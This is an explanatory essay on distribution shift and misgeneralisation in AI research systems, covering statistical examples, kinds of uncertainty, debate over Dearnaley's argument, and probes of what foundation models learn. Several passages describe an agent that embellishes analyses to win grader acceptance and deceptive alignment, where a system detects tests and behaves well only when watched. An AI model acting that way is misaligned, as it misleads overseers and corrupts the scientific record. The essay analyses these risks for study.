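# Misgeneralisation in AI research systems and the statistical methods for detecting and resisting it

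## What distribution shift and misgeneralisation are

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. It can lead to misgeneralisation, in which the model applies a rule that fitted its training data but is wrong for the new cases. Both occur wherever people use AI, but they matter especially in science because scientists mostly want answers about cases that nobody has measured yet.

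A research system is any AI system that people use to produce scientific or technical findings. Some are prediction models, which map a scientific input, such as a molecule or a weather state, to a quantity. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses the current example of predicting enzyme properties on data from the company Novozymes. Others are research agents, in which a language model plans, runs and interprets experiments or analyses over many steps. For example, a chemist might give Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a table of enzyme measurements and ask which mutations make the enzyme more stable. Claude Code then writes analysis code, runs it, reads the output, picks the next analysis and drafts a conclusion. A prediction model that misgeneralises returns a wrong number, but an agent may also base its next ten steps on the error.

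### Covariate shift and concept shift

Statisticians treat training data as a sample from a training distribution. This distribution combines how often each kind of input X occurs, written P(X), with how the outcome Y depends on the input, written P(Y | X). Either can differ between training and use.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input). *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but training did not determine how the classifier handles drawings. The textbook calls covariate shift the natural assumption when the input causes the outcome. Much of chemistry seems to fit this pattern, since a molecule's structure determines its melting point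 regardless of which molecules a laboratory studies.

In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outputs changes. *GeSS* (2023), a benchmark for scientific models under shift, includes the example of predicting a porous crystal's band gap, which is roughly the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. Chemists compute band gaps with density functional theory, a family of approximate quantum calculations. Faster and slower versions of the calculation can give different band gaps for the same crystal. A model trained on values from the faster version will then make predictions that don't match the slower version's values, even though the inputs are identical.

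Concept shift is the harder of the two to handle. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods that estimate how common a class is in a population, argues that no learning method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. The old data contain no information about the new relation, so the model has to be retrained, for instance on newly labelled cases.

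### A straight line through a curve

Fitting a straight line to data from a quadratic curve shows most of what can go wrong. Steinhardt draws this example in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, and the numbers here are added to it. Suppose the true law is y = x² and the training inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The best line y = a + bx minimises the average of (x² − a − bx)².

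The slope b equals the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. On this interval the averages of x, x² and x³ are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The covariance is 1/4 − (1/2)(1/3) = 1/12, and the variance is 1/3 − 1/4, which is also 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line must pass through the point of averages, so a = 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the best line is y = x − 1/6. Its mean squared error is 1/180, so its root-mean-square error is about 0.075, and it is never off by more than 1/6 between 0 and 1.

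At x = 3 the line predicts 2.83. The truth is 9. The error is some 80 times the typical error in training.

Machine learning developers usually guard against poor generalisation with a held-out test, in which they set aside a random part of the data, train the model on the rest and score it on the held-out part. That test does not reveal the problem here, because the held-out points also come from between 0 and 1, where the line's error is only 0.075. More data would not help, since a million further points would only bring the slope and intercept closer to 1 and −1/6. Steinhardt distinguishes this from overfitting, in which data are scarce and the model fits noise. In his example, the best line depends on where the data lie. If the training inputs had come from between 2 and 3, the best line would have been y = 5x − 37/6, with the same error of 0.075. At x = 0 that line predicts −6.17, but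 the true value is 0.

(Someone who plotted the individual errors would have noticed something. They are positive at both ends of the interval and negative in the middle, which is what a bend looks like. An average score hides the pattern.)

The region of validity of a model is the range of conditions in which its users can rely on its predictions, and it depends on how much error they can tolerate. If an error of 1 is acceptable, the line is valid from about x = −0.54 to x = 1.54; if the limit is 0.2, it is valid only slightly beyond the training range. Calculating these limits requires the true curve, which a researcher with only the training data does not have. *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* notes that nearly all scientific models have limited regions of validity, and treats the edge of the training distribution as the corresponding limit for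 a neural network. This is a sensible first guess, though the essay also acknowledges that scientists are often unsure where the limits of even well-tested models are.

We can't tell from the training data alone whether the jump to x = 3 is a covariate shift or a concept shift, though anyone who knows that y = x² holds everywhere will call it a covariate shift. Chen and Xia show that the usual definition of concept shift fails where new inputs lie outside the training range, because the training distribution leaves P(Y | X) undetermined there. They instead pair training inputs with new inputs so that the pairs are as close as possible overall, and measure how far apart the paired outcomes are. They then bound the error in use by the sum of the training error, a multiple of the distance between inputs, and a multiple of the distance between outcomes. The multiples depend on how steeply the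 model and the error measure can change.

For the line, judged by absolute error and used only at x = 3, those terms are about 0.06, 2.5 and 8.67. They add up to a bound of 11.2, which holds but is fairly loose, since the actual error is 6.17. The 8.67 counts as concept shift under this definition, even though the law never changed, because the paired inputs are so far apart. Computing it requires the outcome at x = 3, which is what the researcher wanted to predict.

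### Underspecification

Steinhardt calls a model mis-specified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the truth, as when a straight line is fitted to a parabola. A more flexible model can fit the training data and still be wrong outside their range. Suppose one rule is y = x² everywhere, and another is y = x² up to x = 1 and y = 2x − 1 beyond it. The two rules agree between 0 and 1, but at x = 3 they give 9 and 5. If the training data all lie between 0 and 1, no amount of them can distinguish the rules, and a plot of the errors won't reveal the problem as it would for the straight line.

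*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many different predictors that score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Deep learning is prone to underspecification because a large network can have more adjustable parameters than there are data points. The predictor that training returns then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting weights. Two networks that differ only in their seed can score the same on the held-out data but behave differently on data from another distribution.

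D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the training data favour a wrong rule. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Ink was correlated with cancer in the training images, so the best-scoring model had to use it, and every retrained copy would probably share the fault. Under underspecification, a sound rule scores as well as the unsound ones, and retrained copies learn different rules. Disagreement between copies is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that their rule is sound, since they may all be relying on a cue like the ink.

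### How a research system can fail

The simplest failure under distribution shift is loss of competence. For example, a weather model returns negative rainfall, or an agent's code crashes and the agent repeats the same broken step for an hour. This wastes time and money, but the user can see that something is wrong.

A system can also draw false conclusions while its work still looks competent. The code runs, the statistics are in order and the write-up reads well, but a rule the system relies on no longer holds. The line fails this way at x = 3, where it gives 2.83, a number that doesn't look like an error. This kind of failure is more dangerous for science because the finding can enter the record before anyone has reason to doubt it.

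*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) defines goal misgeneralisation as an agent performing competently but pursuing unintended goals on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs from a distribution other than the training one. The learned goal earned high reward in training because it coincided with the intended goal there. For example, developers might reward a research agent whenever expert graders accept its analyses. The agent could learn to seek true results, or it could learn to seek acceptance. Both goals lead to the same behaviour as long as the graders catch every mistake, but to different behaviour once a problem is too hard for the graders to check. An agent that seeks acceptance could have accurate beliefs about the science and still report something else, so correcting its beliefs would not fix the problem.

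### Kinds of uncertainty

A research system that cannot avoid error might at least report how unsure it is, and the source of that uncertainty matters. Uncertainty is usually divided into aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the outcome itself, as with the roll of a die, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) surveys this distinction.

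Aleatoric uncertainty, which textbooks often call irreducible, is irreducible only for a fixed set of measurements. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, observes that measuring additional features can reduce it in practice. If a reaction's yield varies with humidity that nobody recorded, measuring the humidity makes some of that variation predictable.

The review *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that machine-learning researchers usually use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about a model's parameters after training. After a million points, the line's two parameters are known almost exactly, so epistemic uncertainty in this narrow sense is close to zero, but the prediction at x = 3 is still wrong by 6.17.

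By the standard definition, more data would reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this depends on where the data come from. The paper's construction has two places to measure and one hidden coin. At place 0, every outcome is a fresh coin flip unrelated to the hidden coin. At place 1, the outcome is whatever the hidden coin shows. All the training data come from place 0, and the task is to predict the outcome at place 1. Someone who could see the hidden coin would have no uncertainty about that outcome, so the uncertainty is epistemic. It stays at exactly one bit no matter how much data is collected at place 0, but a single measurement at place 1 removes it.

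The construction is extreme because no training case comes from place 1. Young also works out a noisy version in which a small share of cases do. More data then reduces the uncertainty, but the number of cases needed is inversely proportional to that share. If one case in ten thousand comes from the region of interest, a thousand cases barely reduce the uncertainty there. In practice, then, epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data could reduce, provided the data come from the right region.

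Some uncertainty can't be given a well-founded probability. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, whose *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) distinguished it from risk, where the odds are measurable. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) connects it with unknown unknowns and argues that machine learning mostly leaves it out. Even Bayesian methods, which assign degrees of belief to competing hypotheses, need a list of hypotheses to start from. If the right one is missing, they divide all the belief among wrong ones. For example, if the data came from y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, a Bayesian calculation restricted to straight lines would grow more certain of y = x − 1/6 as data accumulated.

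Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty seems worth keeping for research systems. Lehman and colleagues quote the economist Milton Friedman, who thought the distinction invalid because we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. A researcher can reserve, say, five per cent for "something not on the list", but that doesn't predict what happens at x = 3, and the researcher needs that prediction.

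### Why research invites these failures

A model that sorts parcels will probably handle much the same kinds of parcels tomorrow as today. Researchers look for new cases, such as an untested compound or a climate with more carbon dioxide than any on the instrumental record. As Steinhardt remarks, scientists also often care less about a particular observation than about what it implies for a theory, and the data do not contain the theory. A model can predict the observations well and still support a wrong account of what produces them.

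Research also picks extreme candidates. Suppose a chemist wants the lowest possible y, can choose any x from −3 to 3, and trusts the line. The line slopes upward, so the chemist picks x = −3, where the predicted value is −3.17. The true value there is 9, the highest in the range. The true minimum is at x = 0, inside the training data. A search guided by a model's predictions tends to leave the region where those predictions are accurate. Choosing the top scorer among many noisy candidates also adds a statistical bias.

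Finally, the true answer often comes late. Users report a spam filter's mistakes within hours, but it may take years to learn whether a drug candidate works in patients, and a forecast of a battery's lifetime can't be checked until batteries wear out. Meanwhile, a research agent treats its earlier conclusion as a premise and designs the next experiment around it. It may have spent most of the budget by the time a measurement contradicts that conclusion.

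## Must a system able to do research notice its own failures?

A research agent that wastes its budget on a false premise is bad at research. Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, argued in *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* (2023) that any AI system good at research must therefore have already learned to catch such mistakes, so the systems that misgeneralise badly will be too weak to do much harm. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that at least matches skilled humans at most tasks, including research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

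Dearnaley restricts the argument to value learners, which are systems that try to work out what people prefer and act on their best current understanding of it. He expects disaster if developers instead give a research-capable AGI a fixed, hand-written goal.

### Dearnaley's argument

His reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. An AI system has to be able to do scientific and engineering research before it can improve itself to a catastrophically dangerous level.
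2. Reliable research requires holding rival hypotheses, updating them on evidence, knowing where each model stops working, and correcting for the bias that comes from picking the best of many options.
3. A system that lacks these skills can't do research reliably, which limits how dangerous it can become.
4. A value learner treats human preferences as something to find out, so its model of them is one more scientific model with a limited region of validity.
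5. A value learner that can do research will therefore take the same care over its model of preferences as over its physics, and will avoid actions whose outcomes fall outside the range of either.

Many alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, ask how to stop a system's model of human preferences from giving bad answers on unfamiliar inputs. Dearnaley regards this as one instance of a problem that anyone building a research-capable system has to solve anyway, and suggests leaving it to the people who work on capabilities. He also expects a value learner to take up alignment research on its own, since a better model of human preferences would let it safely do more.

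He sets aside systems that are superhuman only at manipulating people, which might be dangerous without being able to do any science.

### What awareness would require

The list of skills is the most useful part of the argument for someone building or judging a research system, because awareness of misgeneralisation would have to consist of skills like these. The table presents them as a checklist, using the example of a research agent that studies enzyme stability.

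| Requirement | What to look for in the agent |
|---|---|
| Rival hypotheses | It keeps at least two explanations of the data open and works out what each one predicts. |
| A sense of where each model stops working | It records the conditions its data cover, such as temperatures from 20 to 60 °C, and checks each new case against them. |
| Separate treatment of known odds and Knightian uncertainty | It reports measurement noise separately from the chance that it has the wrong model. |
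| Cheap discriminating experiments | Before an expensive run, it looks for a cheap, low-risk measurement on which its hypotheses disagree. |
| Caution where the model may not hold | Near or beyond the edge of its data, it asks, declines, or takes a small step that it can reverse. |

A small calculation shows how several of these work together. A researcher is comparing the two rules from earlier, the parabola y = x² and the rival that becomes the straight line y = 2x − 1 beyond x = 1. She has no reason to favour either, so she starts with a range of probabilities for the parabola, from 10 to 90 per cent. Measurements between 0 and 1 leave that range unchanged, because the rules agree there.

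At x = 2 the parabola predicts 4 and the other rule predicts 3. If the measurement noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, a reading of 4 is e², or about 7.4, times as likely under the parabola. Three such readings multiply the odds in favour of the parabola by about 403, and the range for its probability shrinks to between 97.8 and 99.97 per cent.

This is close to what Dearnaley recommends. A system should start from a range of guessed priors (the probabilities it assigns before seeing the evidence), update the whole range, and judge its plans by whichever remaining probability makes them look worst. Its decisions rest partly on a guess until the range is narrow, when it can bet on the odds much as it would on a die. The system can use the same calculation to find the useful experiment, since three measurements at x = 2 can narrow the range when a million between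 0 and 1 cannot.

But updating alone can't show that every hypothesis on the list is wrong. Suppose the reading at x = 2 is 12, which is 16 standard deviations from the parabola's prediction and 18 from the rival's. Bayes' rule only compares the two, and the parabola comes out e³⁴ times as likely, so the researcher ends up almost certain of a rule that her measurement has refuted. She also has to check whether any hypothesis on her list fits the data, and invent a new one if none does. Dearnaley counts inventing hypotheses among the skills research requires, and accepts that some doubt about whether the right one is on the list will usually remain.

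Models can also stop working because they need too much computation, even when the theory is understood. In principle chemistry follows from quantum theory, but no computer is large enough to derive most of it that way. Chemists use coarser models instead, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, doesn't solve the quantum equations either. Dearnaley describes science as a patchwork of such models, and a researcher has to know which one applies.

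His case for caution rests on what errors tend to do. Acting on a wrong model is a bit like acting at random, and random actions usually make a well-ordered situation worse. Someone who guesses on a multiple-choice test with five options per question will score about 20 per cent, which is a loss for a student who could have scored 90. (It would be a gain for a student who somehow scored zero, and Dearnaley does allow for situations so bad that random changes improve them.)

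That gives the direction of the correction but not its size, which a researcher can only occasionally estimate. For example, if a hundred independent, unrecorded factors each shift an enzyme's melting temperature by about 0.1 °C, together they will typically shift it by √100 × 0.1, or 1 °C. But she usually won't know how many factors there are. *Approximately Bayesian Reasoning*, Dearnaley's companion essay, covers the separate bias that arises when a system picks whichever option has the highest estimate.

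### Could a neural network do this?

When he wrote the essay, Dearnaley knew of no way to get all of this from a neural network alone. He granted that in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, is approximately Bayesian. But a research system also has to separate kinds of uncertainty and check where its models hold. He suspected that this would need mathematics, statistics and computer programs, which a network might use as tools. He noted that human scientists don't usually do science by intuition either. He imagined a system with a critic that would evaluate its plans using equations, checklists, software and statistical models, each with its own range of validity.

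Research agents now work partly in this way. Claude Code can write a program that compares new enzymes with those in the original table, and run it within a minute. This ability doesn't guarantee that an agent will make the comparison unprompted, or change its conclusion if the match is poor, but researchers can measure whether it does. The doubt about neural networks is therefore now less about what they can compute and more about what they do on their own.

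In a later comment under the essay, Dearnaley described it as basically a way of persuading himself that certain concerns, including models going out of distribution, weren't important. He wrote that his thinking had since developed but that he stood by the basic point. He added that any critic who sees how a value learner could fail should explain why the system wouldn't see it too and fix it in time.

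This is a fair challenge, and the objections below are attempts to meet it. Dearnaley has become fairly cautious about its implications. In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (March 2026), he guesses that the work of aligning AI is 10 to 20 per cent done, and he is not comfortable with an AGI aligning itself unsupervised.

### Does research need all of these skills?

Human scientists do good work without having everything on the checklist. In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) warn modellers against treating quantities inside a simulation as though they were quantities in the real world. They consider decisions more robust when based on people's best estimate of the real quantity than when optimised within an imperfect model. Successful scientists would not need this warning if they always knew where their models stopped working. Reviewers, rival groups and failed replications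 catch some errors that individuals miss, so an AI system working among other researchers could contribute a great deal with only half the checklist.

Some research results can also be checked automatically. In mathematics, for example, a program can verify each step of a formal proof. A system that generates thousands of attempts and keeps those that pass does not need to recognise its own failures, because the checker discards them. We could then infer little from its success about how it behaves in toxicology, where no such checker exists.

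It isn't clear that science needs Bayesian updating either. *Against strong bayesianism* points out that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would have to simulate every logically possible universe to be sure it had included the true one, and concludes that studying such a reasoner teaches us little about how real thinking works. Dearnaley has a good reply, since he asks only for approximations built on informed guesses rather than on a prior over all possible worlds.

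His claim that a few good updates make the priors nearly irrelevant is weaker. It holds for the two rules above, which have no adjustable parts, but the Cambridge Machine Learning Group (2021) argues that Bayesian model comparison remains sensitive to priors in practice, and that the textbook version does not work.

Suppose a chemist measures a mutation's effect on melting temperature as 3 °C, with a standard error of 1 °C. She compares the hypothesis of no effect with the hypothesis of some effect, which needs a prior over the effect's size. If she spreads the prior evenly over −10 to +10 °C, the data favour an effect by about 11 to 1. If she spreads it over −100 to +100 °C, the ratio falls to about 1.1 to 1, because most of the prior is now on effects that the measurement rules out. If the effect is real, more measurements would eventually outweigh this tenfold difference, but measurements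 are usually scarce near the frontier of a subject.

The best defence of Dearnaley's premise is that it concerns systems that do research "reliably". A system that works for months without outside correction has to do for itself the checking that reviewers and replications do for a human scientist, so it probably needs most of the checklist. His premise is therefore more convincing for autonomous systems than for assistants.

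An AI assistant can still hurt people without improving itself, for example by wrongly judging a toxic compound safe. When Dearnaley calls an unreliable researcher less dangerous, he is referring to the danger of a system that improves itself until nobody can control it.

### Does care about facts carry over to goals?

If a system has all of these skills, its beliefs will be more accurate, but the skills don't determine what it uses those beliefs for. *To determine alignment difficulty, we need to know the absolute difficulty* points out that science gives a system power whatever its goals are, provided those goals don't interfere with doing science. A system could therefore become far more capable through research without becoming any better aligned.

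Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, show how better beliefs can make a system's failures worse. They consider a system with a learned world model, which predicts what each action will lead to, and a learned reward model, which scores the predicted results. Improving the world model makes the system more competent in new situations, but if the reward model has a systematic bias, the improvement also makes the system better at reaching the wrong goal.

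The agent in the earlier example learned to seek acceptance by expert graders, who accept honest analyses 80 per cent of the time. Its crude model of the graders predicts that they would accept an embellished analysis only half the time, so it stays honest. Then it studies the graders and learns that the real figure is 95 per cent. This more accurate belief leads it to start embellishing.

There is some evidence of this from experiments, cited by Ngo and colleagues, in which researchers put false labels on the examples in a language model's prompt. Smaller models commonly ignored the false labels, whereas larger ones could detect the consistent error and produced more falsehoods because they were better at following the pattern.

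Rob Bensinger argues in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* that getting an AI system to understand human values is far easier than getting it to pursue them. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would still study the goals of any humans around it, because those goals would affect its plans. He also cites a remark that reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs. An agent that expects an enzyme to survive at 80 °C learns that it was wrong when the enzyme falls apart. A wrong goal produces no such surprise, because a system that pursues it successfully gets the result it predicted.

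Dearnaley replies that he assumed a value learner, which treats human feedback as evidence about what people want. It allows for human mistakes, so it would not copy a grader's errors. A toy experiment that Ngo and colleagues describe shows why this assumption matters. Researchers rewarded an agent for opening boxes, each of which required a key. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was always a good idea. In testing, keys outnumbered boxes, and the agent kept competently collecting keys it had no use for. A value learner with the skills on the checklist would see that its training fits two goals, collecting keys and opening boxes, and would ask which one its designers meant. The actual agent had no reason to ask, because it wasn't uncertain about its goal in any way that affected what it did.

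The reply works if developers can build a value learner, and Bensinger doubts that they can. He claims that AI systems won't share human values by default, that giving one of the first research-capable AGIs all of our core values is close to impossible, and that giving it even enough of them to avoid catastrophe is substantially difficult without a breakthrough. His reasons include the enormous variety of possible goals and the number of separate things people care about, any of which a designer might leave out. These claims are informed judgements about systems that nobody had built, and he presents them as strong defaults rather than results and supports them mostly with links to other essays.

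Current models offer some evidence against him. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current large language models are pretty well aligned, though with some issues. A reader's comment on the essay goes further, arguing that today's systems show that intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimisation, and that pushing them away from a benign starting point would take a great deal of selection in training. That helps Dearnaley's argument that a value learner that starts close enough to the right goal will correct its remaining errors.

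But as his title makes clear, Hubinger still thinks the hard part is still to come. The argument also depends on models treating their own goals as open to evidence, and good behaviour in current models doesn't show whether they do.

### Do preferences answer back?

Even a system that is really trying to learn human values needs data. A physicist who doubts her model can run an experiment, and anyone who repeats it properly will get much the same result. Human preferences are harder to measure consistently, especially for situations that nobody has faced.

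Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has worked on this problem, which he calls model splintering. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), a primer on the approach, says that splintering happens when features or concepts shift as the world changes. It argues that alignment is impossible without concept extrapolation, the ability to carry a concept or goal safely from the setting that defined it to a more general one.

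In chemistry, it can be easy to detect when a rule fails outside the conditions where it worked. The ideal gas law treats all gases alike, and at 300 K it predicts a pressure of about 1 bar for one mole in 25 litres. The van der Waals equation, which adds corrections specific to each gas, agrees to within half a per cent for both nitrogen and carbon dioxide. If the mole is compressed into one litre, the ideal gas law predicts 24.9 bar, while the van der Waals equation predicts 24.6 for nitrogen and 22.4 for carbon dioxide. The two gases can then no longer be treated alike, and a chemist can check which equation is more accurate by measuring the pressure.

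A person may not yet hold the values an AI is trying to measure. In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Armstrong imagines an AI chief executive that abandons the usual aim of raising the share price and finds another way to give shareholders value. Its plans involve teddies grown from human brain tissue. The AI is manipulative but breaks no law. Armstrong writes that he could support or oppose its actions depending on the circumstances, and that he would want to know more about whether the teddies can suffer. If an AI asked him what he prefers, it would be prompting him to form a view rather than measuring one he already held, and its description of the teddies could influence which view he formed.

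In episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Armstrong puts such cases on a continuum with ordinary distribution shift, running from the smallest changes in surroundings to changes in the basic categories with which a system describes the world. He says an old concept sometimes has one clear extension and sometimes several possible ones. These two situations need different remedies. An image classifier that fails on cartoon cats needs more pictures, since "cat" still means what it did. When people themselves disagree about what the old word should cover, somebody has to decide, because more examples of its old use won't settle the matter.

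Dearnaley can answer that his value learner would avoid outcomes that people have no settled view of. Such outcomes lie outside the region of validity of any model of people's preferences, so the system should treat them as cases of Knightian uncertainty. He expects this caution to slow AI progress, since the bottleneck might become surveying people about what they want from the new possibilities.

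This seems right, but it relies heavily on the system's ability to tell that it has reached such a case. In physics, it would learn that from failed predictions. With the teddies, it could correctly predict that shareholders would approve, get their approval, and never see a sign that anything was wrong.

Dearnaley concedes that statistical problems are probably more common and harder in the soft sciences, which include the study of human preferences. He can imagine developers building a system that does well enough in the hard sciences to improve itself rapidly but isn't yet competent in the soft ones. He answers that a value learner would recognise this gap as urgent and close it before going further, and that closing it is a problem in statistics and computer science, where the system is already strong.

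A system able to do research could plausibly notice some of its own failures. For example, it can test its understanding of people by predicting survey results before it runs the surveys, and repeated misses would reveal a problem. But better statistics can't produce data that don't exist, such as how people will feel about a technology ten years after adopting it, and by then the decision may be hard to reverse.

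### When the system can recognise a test

A sense of where a model stops working seems more obviously good for safety than anything else on the checklist, though Ngo and colleagues describe how a misaligned system could use the same skill for a different purpose.

The argument starts with a system that has learned a goal other than the one its developers reward. If it cares only about the immediate result, it pursues its own goal during training, earns low reward, and training changes it. If it plans further ahead, it may work out that behaving well during training keeps its goal intact and makes people more likely to deploy it. It then behaves as intended until training ends, and pursues its own goal afterwards. Researchers call this deceptive alignment.

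The plan requires the system to tell training from deployment by detecting a distribution shift. Even a very small shift can be enough, because a system with a lot at stake has reason to attend to small differences. Ngo and colleagues compare such a system to employees who work much harder when the manager is present.

They also tested one part of this ability. They showed GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, news articles and asked whether each one could be part of its pre-training data, the large body of text it first learned from. It classified every article correctly, using its knowledge of when that data ended. When they removed the explicit dates, it still used cues in the text to infer which articles were too recent. As they acknowledge, this tests only whether a model can spot text that is incompatible with its pre-training, which is easier than distinguishing a realistic evaluation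 from real use. GPT-4 also had no evident motive to exploit what it inferred. The experiment shows that part of the ability existed several model generations ago, but the rest of the argument is a hypothesis about more capable systems.

Dearnaley's value learner would have no reason to behave this way, because its goal is better served when its developers find its mistakes. This is the best reply available, but it again depends on the system already having roughly the right goal. Making the system worse at detecting distribution shift is hardly an alternative, because a research agent that can't distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones will misgeneralise without detecting it.

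The natural way to test whether an agent notices the limits of its knowledge is to give it data from outside its usual range and see whether it becomes more careful. However, an agent good enough to pass may also be good enough to recognise the test. Its caution is decent evidence that it can detect those limits, but weaker evidence that it will be as careful when it believes nobody is checking.

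## Testing prediction models outside their training range

A prediction model can score well because it has learned the mechanism that produces the data, or because it has learned a shortcut, a regularity that holds in the training data and fails elsewhere. A random held-out sample can't show which, as with the straight line fitted to a parabola. Testers don't have to worry that the model will behave better when it recognises a test, because a prediction model doesn't plan.

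### Hold-outs, altered inputs and fine-tuning

In a regime hold-out, developers remove a whole range of conditions from training and test the model on that range. Suppose a researcher has data on y = x² between 0 and 1 but fits a line only to the lower half. The best line is y = 0.5x − 1/24, with a root-mean-square error of 0.019. A random held-out sample from the lower half gives the same error. On the upper half the error is 0.29, about 16 times as large, so she learns, without collecting new data, that the line extrapolates badly.

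The test needs data that cover a wide range, and usually a model that the tester has the resources to retrain. It also can't check predictions beyond the range of the data, so it could not distinguish between the two rules from earlier that agree up to x = 1.

An altered-input test changes an input in a way that has a known consequence. If the researcher knows only that y is proportional to the square of x, she knows that doubling x must quadruple y. The line fitted to the full range, y = x − 1/6, predicts 0.23 at x = 0.4 and 0.63 at x = 0.8, which is a ratio of 2.7. She needs no new measurement and no retraining, so this test suits a finished model whose training data are secret. It does require her to know part of the physics already. (For research agents, the counterpart is a simulated world with altered laws.)

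The third procedure is to fine-tune the model, or train it further, on a small data set for a new task and then examine its predictions for the remaining cases. Many functions fit a small data set, and the ones a model tends to pick, known as its inductive bias, can show what it learned in earlier training. This test is most suitable when people plan to adapt the model to new tasks and have a candidate mechanism to compare it with.

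### Orbits and force laws

Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the geometry of its orbit. Newton's laws explained the orbits and also answered questions such as how strongly the sun pulls on the planet. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) tests whether a neural network also goes from predicting orbits to learning the laws that explain them. Developers train a foundation model broadly so that others can adapt it to many tasks. The paper's model was a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, trained on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. On held-out systems its R² was above 0.9999, so its predictions accounted for nearly all the variation in position.

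In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a solar system consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The inductive bias probe tests whether the model extrapolates from that state:

1. Create many small data sets in which the output depends only on the state. For orbits there were 100 sets of 100 examples, and each output was a linear function of the state.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each set.
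3. Have every copy make predictions for the same new inputs.
4. Check whether inputs in similar states receive similar predictions, using as a yardstick an "oracle", a simple model that is given the true state.

The probe tests whether a model's extrapolations depend on the state of the system. It doesn't score their accuracy, since several extrapolations may be consistent with the physics. For orbits, the model's extrapolations mostly didn't depend on the state. The model made similar predictions for very different states, and its predictions differed even when the states were very similar.

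Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict forces. After training on 1 per cent of the force vectors in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on force magnitudes from simulated systems and used symbolic regression to search for a formula that reproduced its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The same search recovered the correct law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

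The comparison with the oracle is somewhat uneven because the oracle had the masses. When a planet is much lighter than its star, its mass hardly affects its orbit, so a record of positions contains almost no information about the size of the force on it. The experiment was designed to reduce this problem by including two labelled points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data for the force magnitudes. Only the distance changes along an orbit, so a force of 4 units at one distance must be 1 unit at twice that distance, whatever the planet's mass. In a further run, Vafa and colleagues trained a model on pairs of bodies whose masses came from the same range. That model did no better, and the symbolic regression returned a force that falls off exponentially with distance.

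They also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of those moments, without telling the models that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor. The trial covered five solar systems and used models that are now well out of date, so it provides little evidence about current ones.

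### What the Othello models learned instead

The same probe shows the shortcut more clearly in two simpler settings. In the first, a marker moves along a line of five positions, and each step is left, right or stay. Starting from position 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so a model that tracks position should make the same predictions after both. One score measures whether the model makes matching predictions for sequences that end in the same state, and another measures whether it distinguishes sequences that end in different states. Both scores run from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one.

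Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network, and all five made only legal moves on the line. But the transformer scored 0.48 for matching and 0.68 for separating, while an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

The second setting was the board game Othello. After the transformer was trained on 20 million games, its top prediction was a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time. When fine-tuned on small tasks, it scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer trained only on those tasks scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on the games had made the network worse at telling boards apart.

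The likely reason is that different boards can allow the same set of next moves, so a network that only has to predict moves can merge those boards without making its predictions worse. All five types of network were more likely to treat two different boards alike when their legal moves matched. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the whole board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right.

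### Do larger models and more pretraining help?

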